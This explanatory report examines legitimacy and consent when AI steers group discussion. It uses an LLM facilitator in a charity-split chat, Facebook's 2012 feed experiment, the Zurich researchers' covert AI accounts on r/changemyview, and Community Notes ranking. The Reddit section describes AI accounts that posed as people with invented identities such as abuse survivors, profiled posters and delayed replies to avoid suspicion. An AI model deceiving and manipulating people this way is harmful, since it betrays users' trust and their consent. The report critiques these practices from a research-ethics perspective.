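# Legitimacy and consent when AI systems steer group deliberation

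## Facilitation, steering, legitimacy and consent: the basic ideas

Some AI systems change how people discuss a question together and what they decide. A few rank posts by whether opposing sides approve of them. Others draft statements that a divided group might endorse, or facilitate live conversations. Many newer systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read, write and classify language.

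A citizens' jury of a few dozen people can discuss a question carefully but leaves nearly everyone out, while an online consultation can collect thousands of comments that nobody has time to read closely. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that AI could ease this trade-off between scale and depth. But whoever designs such a system gains some influence over what the group concludes, and it is often unclear who gave them that influence or whether the participants agreed to it.

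### A charity budget and a facilitator

In November 2025, three strangers using the names Bear, Badger and Alligator had five minutes in an online chat to decide how to split a donation among the charities WildAid, the International Fund for Animal Welfare and Global Housing for Orphans. An LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also took part in the chat, labeled "Facilitator". The transcript appears in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026).

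Bear started with 40 percent for each animal charity and 20 percent for the orphans. Badger also favored the animals but gave no figures. Alligator had put 50 percent on each animal charity and nothing on the orphans, and added "I can definitely change." The facilitator summarized this as a strong shared preference for animals, restated the two splits, and asked whether there was room for the orphans or whether the group was "firm on focusing solely on animal welfare." Bear then offered to raise both animal charities to 50. In its next summary, the facilitator proposed a 50/50/0 split and invited arguments for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. Nobody argued for one. The facilitator announced a unanimous consensus less than three minutes after its opening message.

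The 50/50/0 plan came from Alligator, not the facilitator. But in its summaries, the facilitator turned Alligator's loosely held plan into the proposal under discussion, then asked the others, one after another, to confirm it, and Badger's own numbers never came up.

The three may well have reached the same result anyway, since all of them liked the animal charities better. A single transcript cannot show what they would have done without the facilitator. Comparing many groups gives better evidence. Parisi and colleagues found that one facilitator design lowered the share going to a different charity, the Global Fund for Women, by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator.

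Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before forming a view or making a decision. The chat was deliberation, though hurried, and Badger did give a reason, that animals have fewer fundraisers working for them. Facilitation is help with the process of a discussion, such as summaries, turn-taking and questions, that leaves the conclusion to the group. Steering is any influence of a system's design on what a group discusses, how it discusses it or what it concludes, whether or not anyone intended it.

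Steering in this sense is very hard to avoid. A human chair steers by deciding who speaks first, and a plain chronological feed steers toward whoever posted last. Describing an influence as steering therefore doesn't imply that it is wrong, but the difficulty of avoiding steering doesn't make every instance acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but a job candidate is still not entitled to bump a rival out of the door on the way to the interview.

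### Where an AI system can act on a group

An AI system can change three things about a group's deliberation: which contributions people see, how those contributions are reworded or summarized, and who or what takes part.

Nobody can read ten thousand comments, so some process has to select which ones people see. Weinberg imagines a city's online forum about a proposed homeless shelter, where an algorithm tuned for engagement ranks an angry rant with hundreds of reactions above a careful comment about the trade-offs. An alternative is bridging, which favors content or proposals that win approval from people who usually disagree. A bridging rule would probably demote the rant, but it could also demote a comment that one side considers vital and the other dislikes. Under either rule, the selection happens before any reasoning starts, so readers cannot consider arguments they were never shown.

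Rewording can strip a contribution of its content even when every contribution is included. In another of Weinberg's invented cases, a state government asks about health care and receives 15,000 responses in three languages. Participants are split over whether rural clinics or urban hospitals should come first, but the AI summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure." Both camps could recognize something of their own view in that phrase. Consensus drafting is the use of AI to write a statement that as many members of a group as possible will endorse, so wording is the whole task. A good draft may express common ground that nobody had put into words, but a bad one uses a phrase vague enough to cover the dispute.

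AI can also change who takes part in the discussion. Automatic captions and translation let in people who would otherwise have stayed away. An AI facilitator adds a speaker, and in the facilitated chats from Bear's group, it wrote on average more than four times as many words as the three people combined. An AI account that poses as a person also adds a speaker, but the others don't know it is an AI. Real systems often act at several of these points at once. Bear's facilitator, for example, joined the chat but had its effect mainly through summaries.

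### Why the route to a decision matters

In theories of deliberative democracy, how a group reaches a decision matters a great deal, even if everyone votes at the end or sets their own slider, as the charity participants did. The core claim is that collective decisions gain legitimacy when free and equal people reach them by giving one another reasons, and that merely counting preferences does not achieve this. *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (Cohen, 1989) is an early and influential statement of the idea.

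*What Deliberative Democracy Means*, by the political theorists Gutmann and Thompson (2004), gives the fullest definition for present purposes. Under this definition, citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the decisions they impose. Those reasons must be ones that the people receiving them can understand and that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. The discussion aims at a decision that binds everyone for a time but stays open to challenge. Their running example is the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The deliberation beforehand was poor and did not stop the war. But because the Bush administration had publicly given reasons, such as the threat of weapons of mass destruction, critics could later show that those reasons were inadequate.

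When an algorithm ranks a comment so low that few people see it, it usually leaves nothing comparable to review. Gutmann and Thompson allow citizens to rely on experts they cannot fully check, provided the experts explain the basis of their conclusions in understandable terms and citizens have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a record of reliable judgment. It seems fair to hold an AI summary to the same standard. By Weinberg's account, current practice mostly falls short, since participants and even organizers cannot easily check the tool's work.

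Raising agreement does not by itself improve deliberation, because agreement is not part of the definition. Gutmann and Thompson do not expect deliberation "always or even usually" to produce it. Good results are not enough to make a decision legitimate either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a disagreement between theorists who think a fair procedure alone makes a decision legitimate and others, including Jürgen Habermas, who also consider the quality of the outcome. Both groups require people to take part in the process of justification, so both would have grounds to object to an AI facilitator that led a group to a wiser decision while doing most of the thinking itself.

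### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Legitimacy is the rightful standing of a power or decision, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has that standing. Most political philosophers use "legitimacy" for the standing itself, but the sociologist Max Weber, who wanted to explain why people obey, used it for the belief alone. David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, took a position between the two. He held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their simply believing it legitimate is not enough.

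The distinction matters because surveys can measure only the belief. Participants in the charity experiment tended to prefer the rounds with an AI facilitator, and many praised it for including everyone. Judged by a questionnaire alone, the facilitators would have seemed successful, but they did not make the number of speaking turns any more even.

Perceived legitimacy is still worth having because a group that makes contested decisions depends on losers' consent, which is acceptance of a decision as fair by those whose preferred option lost. Gutmann and Thompson count this among the purposes of deliberation, since people who do not get what they want may accept the result more readily if others have considered their claims on the merits. An AI system could produce the acceptance without the consideration. A warm, accurate paraphrase of someone's view may make that person feel heard even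 if no one else in the group has considered it.

### Consent for one person, authorization for a group

Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a person who knows what will be done and may refuse. It suits medicine fairly well, because a doctor can treat one patient and not another. It is harder to apply to a group discussion, where participants share a facilitator. If Alligator had wanted the facilitator gone and Bear had wanted it to stay, one of them would have had to accept the other's choice.

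So besides individual consent, groups need authorization, the act or procedure that gives someone the right to decide how their discussion will be steered. A vote of the members or a decision by an elected council might provide it. Clicking "accept" on a platform's terms of service is much less likely to.

John Locke gave the classic argument linking legitimacy to consent. He held that no one comes under another's political power without consenting, but that people who consent to form one body bind themselves to the decisions of its majority. John Simmons, a modern follower, argues that the consent must be actual, so a state may be morally defensible and still lack legitimate authority over people who never agreed to it. The users of a social media platform, or the people who happen to reply under the same post, have mostly never agreed to be a body that decides things together, so it is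 hard to say whose majority would count under Locke's argument.

Consent and authorization can therefore each exist without the other. An elected council may authorize an AI-run consultation that many residents would individually have declined. Conversely, every participant in a study may consent to an AI facilitator although no one has authorized it on behalf of the non-participants whom the result will affect.

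### Persuasion and manipulation

In this report, persuasion means influence through reasons or evidence that a person can examine and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgment. Its definition is disputed, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, raises the suspicion that no definition will ever capture it. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) treats manipulation as a form of power, alongside persuasion, coercion and physical force.

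Manipulation can affect consent as well as outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, people commonly think that it undermines the validity of consent, and medical ethicists widely hold that view. If a system manipulates someone into accepting a facilitator, that person has arguably not given valid consent. It is easier to overlook that a person can freely agree to a facilitator's presence and still be manipulated during the discussion.

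Bear's facilitator gave no argument for 50/50/0, so it was not persuading anyone in the sense above. Whether repeating a proposal and asking people to agree to it is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined.

### Five questions to ask of each system

The cases differ widely in setting and scale, so a common set of questions helps in comparing them. Bear's chat can serve as a first test of those questions.

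1. Who chose the aim? These systems push toward something: agreement, say, or lower affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. In the charity chat the researchers chose. They instructed the model to help the group "move towards group consensus on an exact allocation spread," and they gave groups that agreed more weight in the final payout. A group left to itself might have been content to report that it disagreed. In public consultations, Weinberg warns, private companies often make such choices without a democratic mandate.

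2. Who could refuse, and at what cost? The three participants had given informed consent to a paid study, and leaving would have cost them little. A resident who walks out of a city consultation gives up a say in the result, which makes the right to refuse worth less. Some of the people affected never get the question at all. Nobody in the chat spoke for the orphans' charity.

3. What did the organizers disclose? There is a lot they could disclose: that an AI is present, what its instructions are, what it tends to do to a group's conclusions. Parisi and colleagues told participants whenever an LLM was in the discussion. They could not have warned anyone about the drift away from the women's charity, because they discovered it only when they analyzed the results. Where no one has measured a system's effects, even an entirely candid organizer has little to say about them.

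4. Who could contest or reverse the steering? After the chat each participant entered a final allocation alone, so Bear could still have put the orphans back at 20 percent. People who read an AI summary of their own consultation often have no such step. Weinberg proposes showing participants how the tool classified what they wrote and letting them flag mistakes, which would give them something specific to object to.

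5. By what means did it work? Parisi and colleagues suspect that a facilitator that restates a proposed split turns it into an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments toward it. They base this on reading transcripts, and they did not run an experiment to isolate the effect. If they are right, the facilitators moved real money without making a case for moving it, and a participant who wanted to push back would have had no argument to answer.

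## Covert experiments on Facebook and Reddit users

Bear, Badger and Alligator knew they were in a study and could see which speaker was the AI. Researchers experimented on users of Facebook in 2012 and of a Reddit debating forum in 2024 and 2025 without warning them. On Facebook they changed which posts people saw, and on Reddit they added AI accounts that posed as people.

### A week of altered Facebook feeds

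From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed it with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, and they published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. They wanted to know whether people pick up moods from friends' posts without meeting or talking to them.

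The News Feed already filtered friends' posts because there were usually too many to read, and the experiment added a second filter. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of emotional words. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10 to 90 percent chance, depending on the user, of being omitted from the feed on a given viewing. Another group lost negative posts in the same way, and two control groups lost a comparable share of posts at random. Users could still see all of a friend's posts on that friend's own page.

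The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts led people to use fewer negative words and more positive ones. The researchers argued that this increase in positive words showed people were not simply copying the tone around them. However, counting words is a crude way to measure mood, and the largest of these differences was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which only a huge sample could have detected.

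The paper's claim about consent caused more trouble than its findings. The paper said that software classified the posts and no researcher read them, so the work complied with the Data Use Policy, which every user accepts before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research." But users could not have learned about this experiment by accepting the policy, and they could not decline an experiment they did not know about.

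According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research book *Bit by Bit*, critics' main complaints were that users had consented only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Cornell's review board had decided that the experiment fell outside its program because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, explained that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on human research subjects. Verma defended the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and opting out. The journal did not retract the paper.

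### AI accounts in a debating forum

The Facebook users were mostly reading friends' news, whereas people come to r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users, to deliberate. Someone posts an opinion, others must challenge it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any comment that leads them to reconsider. The rules prohibit undisclosed AI content.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to comment on 1,061 posts there. Their draft results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describe the procedure. An LLM first screened out posts that required knowledge of recent events. The researchers then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

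- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalized condition, another LLM first read up to 100 of the poster's past posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The models wrote with that profile in hand.
- In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

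In every condition the system generated 16 candidate replies, and an LLM judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes so that the reply would not seem suspiciously fast. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

Many of these comments included an invented life story. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) listed some of the invented identities for the forum's users: a Black man who disagreed with Black Lives Matter, a counselor for people traumatized by abuse, a rape victim, and a patient whom a foreign hospital had treated badly. One comment was written as if by a male survivor of statutory rape at 15 and gave details of the woman responsible. The researchers said they had checked every comment, so someone on the team had presumably read this one and approved it.

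The team started with 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, as Ho reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), and the team continued with the other 13. In the draft, the researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments, although Reddit's own systems had evidently found something wrong with most of the accounts.

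### How well the AI comments persuaded

Personalized comments earned deltas 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and community-aligned ones 9 percent, compared with a human baseline of 3 percent. According to the draft, the personalized system did better than about 99 percent of the forum's regular commenters.

The researchers calculated these figures after discarding every post that someone later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. They do not state whether they treated the human baseline the same way. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8 percent. That count has a different denominator, so it doesn't contradict the draft, but it makes the headline rates look less reliable. A delta also records what someone was willing to concede in a thread that day, which is no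 evidence that they still held the new view a month later.

Profiling the posters seems to have helped the researchers very little. The 95 percent confidence intervals were 13 to 25 percent for the personalized rate and 12 to 23 percent for the generic rate, so the one-point gap between the two rates could easily be chance. None of the three conditions isolated the effect of the invented identities, so the experiment cannot show whether a fake survivor's testimony persuaded people who would have dismissed the same argument from a stranger with no story.

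### What the university and Reddit did

The Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024 as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarization in political discussion. A university spokeswoman told Ho that the committee had warned that this study would be exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the committee's assessments are only recommendations. The researchers went ahead and cited the committee's approval in their draft.

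According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had authorized arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without going back to the committee.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, in a planned disclosure. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to apologize, review how the study was approved, and advise against publication. The ethics commission replied that it had issued the principal investigator a formal warning but had no legal power to stop publication. The university added that the project "yields important insights" and that its risks were minimal, so suppressing it would be disproportionate.

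On April 26 the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. He also said the company had banned all the accounts involved, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

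Within days the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologized and said they had permanently stopped using the data. By then the draft was already public, and Retraction Watch had kept a copy. The moderators had wanted to block publication to deter future researchers, but the draft's main numbers circulated even though it was never published.

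### Would disclosure have spoiled the result?

The researchers defended themselves on Reddit. They argued that earlier persuasion studies had mostly used paid participants who knew they were being observed, that people who have been warned may respond differently, and that malicious users of AI will not ask permission. They wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" to find out how well AI persuades people who don't suspect it, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

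This argument has some merit. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's data without experimenting on anyone, but such a test can't show whether a real poster would have changed their mind.

Research ethics allows some studies without full consent. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) lets an ethics committee waive or alter the consent requirement if the researcher demonstrates that the research would not be feasible otherwise and that it poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life. The statement was written for health research, so it did not bind the Zurich team, but it addresses the same problem.

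The Zurich defense needs a looser standard of feasibility than the Ottawa Statement provides. When researchers fear that informing participants will bias the results, Weijer and colleagues recommend altering the consent process before considering a waiver. For example, participants might agree to the study without learning which treatment they are getting. The recommendations are more lenient for doctors, teachers and other professionals, and list a threat to the validity of the results among the circumstances that can justify a waiver. Posters on r/changemyview could have agreed in advance that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI, without knowing which ones. Forewarned people are more suspicious, so the study would have measured something slightly different, but it would still have been much closer to real life than a paid survey.

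The risk condition is harder to judge. In the researchers' favor, the posters had asked strangers to argue with them, and the accounts made only 10 to 15 posts a day in a forum that averaged 7,000. Being lied to online is also arguably a risk of daily life. But liars don't usually compile a profile of each target's ethnicity and politics, and people discussing sexual abuse could reasonably be hurt to learn that a language model had posed as a fellow survivor.

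The defense is weakest on the invented identities. Even if the researchers had to conceal that an AI was writing, the AI did not have to claim to have been raped. It could have argued about abuse without inventing a personal history. The researchers did not test these lies as a separate condition, which they should have done if their purpose was to study how real propagandists would lie. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research. The invented identities had little such value because they contributed nothing identifiable to the findings.

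The usual remedy for withholding information is debriefing, or telling participants afterward what was done and why, though this comes too late for anyone who would have refused to take part. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends debriefing when advance disclosure might confound an experiment, preferably on a site that the researchers control. The Zurich team disclosed its experiment as planned, but only to the forum's moderators at first. The moderators told users about a month later.

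### One member cannot agree for the others

Even if every original poster had consented to the Reddit experiment, other users would still have read the AI's comments, replied to them and perhaps changed their own minds, because threads on r/changemyview are public. The researchers measured only the posters' deltas. Similarly, when the software in Facebook's experiment hid a happy post, the friend who wrote it lost part of their audience, whether or not that friend was also a subject.

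Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked in a post quoted by Retraction Watch whether the forum could serve its mission if people could no longer trust that they were talking to other people. Individual consent forms do not cover this harm to the community, because no individual is entitled to accept it for everyone else.

Medical researchers faced this difficulty in cluster randomized trials, which assign whole groups, such as schools, hospital wards or villages, to one treatment or another. If a trial treats a village's water supply, a resident who objects can hardly avoid taking part. *Ethical and policy issues in cluster randomized trials*, the plan for the research behind the Ottawa Statement, raises the question of whether all members of a group must consent if all will be affected, and what happens when one declines.

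Trials have often relied on a gatekeeper, a person or body that speaks for the group, such as a school principal or a mayor. Researchers gave gatekeepers very different powers. In a Canadian trial of a school exercise program, principals agreed to enroll their schools and teachers then accepted the program on the pupils' behalf, regardless of what parents had said about having their children evaluated. Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, argue that this gives gatekeepers too much authority. Proxy consent is meant for people who cannot decide for themselves, and normally comes from someone who knows them well. But most members of a group are competent adults, and a mayor doesn't know what each of them values.

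The Ottawa Statement therefore bars gatekeepers from consenting on behalf of individuals, but lets them give or refuse permission to enroll the group as a group when the study could substantially affect its shared interests. Gallo and colleagues count the group's ways of deliberating and making decisions among those interests. The gatekeeper's role must carry the authority to make the decision about enrollment, and the members must recognize that authority. Permission allows researchers to ask individuals for consent but doesn't replace asking them. If the gatekeeper refuses, researchers may not enroll the group.

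Many groups have nobody with that standing. For these groups, Gallo and colleagues recommend consultation, for example through open forums or advisory boards. Consultation can improve a study's design, but the researchers do not have to follow the advice they receive.

The moderators of r/changemyview fit the gatekeeper's role fairly well. They enforce the forum's rules and regularly help researchers who approach them first. They said they would have refused this study, and on the Ottawa view that refusal would have been enough to keep the forum out of it. It is less clear that they could have authorized the study, because approval would have changed the forum members had joined by exposing them to something its rules had promised to exclude. In any case, the moderators could not have agreed on a poster's behalf to let an AI infer that poster's ethnicity.

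Facebook had no separate gatekeeper, since the company ran the experiment, owned the feed and set the terms that supposedly established users' consent. British guidelines that Gallo and colleagues discuss require gatekeepers to avoid conflicts of interest and to disclose any they cannot avoid. It is hard to see how a company could meet that standard while approving its own study.

### Do people simply dislike experiments?

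Defenders of such research also point out that Facebook constantly adjusts its feed and that users rarely complain about any single adjustment. They ask why comparing two versions should be worse than imposing one of them on everyone.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) investigated this inconsistency in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants and names the Facebook experiment as one of the controversies behind the work. In the first study, people read one of three versions of a story about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. The director either printed the precautions on doctors' badges, put up posters, or assigned patients at random to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate),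 the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The researchers found the same pattern in most of the other settings they tried, and among health professionals.

Part of the reaction was about consent. In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues analyzed written explanations, 18 percent of participants judging an experiment complained that nobody had asked or notified the people affected. Fewer than 1 percent of those judging a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

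Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) disputed the finding in *Experimentation Aversion*, arguing that a statistical error had produced most of it and that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst option. For example, if a fifth of people object to badges and a different fifth object to posters, two fifths have a reason to object to a trial of both, even if none of them dislike experiments. The original group replied with *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), which reported that some people object to an experiment while approving of both its options. Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a direct repeat but not consistently in six modified versions, and concluded that it does not generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion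 is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the modified versions had changed too many things at once to support that conclusion. The effect is probably real in some settings, but nobody has established how widely it applies.

Even if fully accepted, a defense based on the study by Meyer and colleagues would help Facebook only somewhat and the Zurich team hardly at all, because the study deliberately used pairs of policies that people found acceptable on their own. Facebook users might accept a feed that shows fewer gloomy posts, but perhaps not one that withholds friends' good news. On r/changemyview, one of the two policies was to let undisclosed AI accounts with false biographies argue with members, and the forum had already banned such undisclosed accounts.

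## Community Notes and ranking by agreement across divides

Community Notes, a program on X (formerly Twitter), attaches short corrections to misleading posts. Readers see a correction only if raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. Anyone can inspect this filter, whereas Facebook's users in 2012 could not have learned that a second filter was running on their feeds. Volunteers write the notes, and since 2025 AI systems have written them too. The program began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta now runs its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

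### Rewarding agreement instead of engagement

Large platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and watch time. Ovadya (2022) argued in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that this choice matters beyond the feed, because attention can be turned into money and power. People attend to threats and to attacks on their enemies, so engagement ranking gives such posts more reach. Politicians and journalists who want reach then learn to produce more of them. Ovadya acknowledged that this account is simplified. Real systems combine many signals, and researchers disagree about how far ranking divides people, partly because platforms share so little data.

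Ovadya proposed instead to reward content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, including on divisive topics. A chronological feed would not do this, since it rewards whoever posts most. Letting users choose their ranking system would not do it either if every option still rewarded division.

Ovadya and Luke Thorburn developed the idea further in 2023. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) quotes a definition of bridging-based ranking as algorithms that aim to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides" and so allow for productive conflict as well as cooperation. The definition gives a purpose but no way to measure it. Designers usually measure approval from opposing sides, which is easier to count than understanding or trust but isn't the same thing.

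Approval from opposing sides can be counted in several ways. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues note that nobody has yet defined bridging with full rigor, and they compare the formulas of two deliberation platforms. Remesh scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least, while Polis, which governments have used for consultations, multiplies the groups' approval rates together. Suppose one group has 70 people, the other has 30, and 60 of the 100 approve a statement. Remesh's score is highest when 60 percent of each group approves. Polis's score is highest when all 30 people in the smaller group approve and only 30 in the larger group do. The two platforms could therefore rank the same pair of statements in opposite orders.

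Blair and colleagues object that both formulas rely on a single division of the participants into groups. For each comment, their approach splits people into those who approved it and those who didn't, and checks how well a given statement does on both sides of that split. It then averages the results across all the comments. In one version, a statement scores higher when the people who approve it disagree about more of the other comments. In tests on real votes, their scores held up better than Polis's when many votes were missing.

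### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software then models every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how generously people rate in general, and the rater term reflects how lenient this rater is. The last part is large and positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways. The remaining approval goes into the note term, which is the note's score.

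The software infers people's viewpoints from their votes, without being given their political affiliations. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that it finds the characteristic that best accounts for differences in how people rate. That characteristic closely tracks political ideology. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses a single dimension "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as the data grow. For now, a note that unites left and right but divides people in some other way could be treated as having consensus support.

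The software chooses all the terms together to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), it repeats the calculation every hour on about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. X shows a note if its term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint factor is between -0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. The 0.40 threshold already appears in *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm.

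A simplified example shows why a popular note can fail. The overall mean and the rater terms are zero, and every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or -1. Twenty people rate each of two notes.

Seven of the 10 raters on each side rate Note A helpful. The model has to match an average of 0.7 on both sides, so the note term plus the note's viewpoint and the note term minus its viewpoint must both equal 0.7. The note term is therefore 0.7 and the viewpoint is zero.

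Note B gets helpful ratings from all 16 raters on one side and from none of the 4 on the other. The sum must equal 1 and the difference must equal 0, so the note term and the viewpoint are both 0.5. B has higher raw approval than A, 80 percent against 70, but a lower score. In this simple case the note term is the average of the two sides' approval rates, 100 percent and zero for B, so another thousand supporters from the same side would leave it at 0.5.

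A term of 0.5 would still clear the 0.40 threshold, although B's viewpoint of 0.5 would just fail the other test. The real system also penalizes large terms, and it penalizes note terms five times as heavily as viewpoints. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the note term works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note. With penalties of that size, A's term falls to about 0.48 and B's to about 0.32, so X would show A and not B. (In the full model the overall mean and the rater terms also absorb some of the approval, so both notes would probably score lower still.)

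The imaginary ratings matter most when real ones are scarce. At 70 percent approval on both sides, A would need at least 12 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte also points out that an additional favorable rating can even lower a note's score if the model attributes most of it to the rater's leniency or viewpoint.

### Effects, delays and notes that readers never see

People share a post much less once a note appears on it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own engineers, cites a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell 46 percent after a note was attached. It also cites Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. The notes are usually right, at least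 about COVID-19 vaccines, the subject researchers have checked most closely. In a sample of notes about the vaccines, 97 percent were entirely accurate.

None of those sharing figures measures belief, since a reader may decline to repost a claim and still believe it. Drolsbach and colleagues did find that people trusted notes more than generic misinformation flags, largely because a note explains what is wrong with the post.

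The bigger limitation is that most notes never appear. Laprevotte reports that X shows 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post went up. DiResta, writing in *Briefing* in October 2026, put the share of notes stuck at "Needs More Ratings" at 88 percent and described it as fairly stable over three years. Readers never see a note on 91 percent of the posts that attract at least one proposed note.

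Notes lose much of their benefit because they appear late. Earlier studies that Laprevotte reviews found that a note typically became visible after about 80 percent of a post's engagement had happened. If the note then halves the remaining engagement, the total falls by only about a tenth. This rough calculation fits the finding that the program's rollout reduced overall engagement with misinformation only slightly. Professional fact-checkers are not obviously faster. During the 2022 US midterms, their median check came four days after a misleading narrative first appeared.

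Notes stay at "Needs More Ratings" for two reasons. Some divide their raters, as B did, and others get too few ratings. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 waiting notes that had passed every check except the 0.40 threshold and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Waiting seldom helped these notes. Among the older ones, 44 percent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

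This second failure looks fixable. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 35,945 notes that X had not, and raters graded those about as highly as the notes that only X's system had published. It also missed about a quarter of the notes X published. In late 2025, X began using an additional scoring method of its own that allows notes to be published with fewer ratings.

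Notes that divide their raters are a harder problem, because the algorithm is working as its designers intended. If one party badly wants to believe a false claim about an election, an accurate correction may get the same pattern of ratings as B. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analyzed all 1.9 million notes that had received ratings by March 2025 and compared the results with ideological data from 13 countries. It treats the weakness as part of the design.

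Raters can also exploit the need for cross-party approval. In simulations Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes it targeted. Other research found that accounts could manipulate the algorithm by pretending to agree across party lines.

### AI systems as note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. By the following September, the number of notes shown each day had grown by 86 percent. Most of the AI output comes from a system called the Community Writer, which produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed ones in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues.

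The Community Writer starts with posts that users have asked to have checked, either by pressing a request button or by replying with a question such as "Is this true?" A model predicts which of these posts could earn a successful note. Two versions of Grok, X's LLM, search for sources and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that look unlikely to succeed. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three people have rated it.

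One of the two Grok models was trained on records of what earlier raters had found helpful. The Zurich team similarly trained a model on Reddit comments that had earned deltas. X, however, labels the AI notes on the rating form and on each note's detail page, so raters can know that an AI wrote them.

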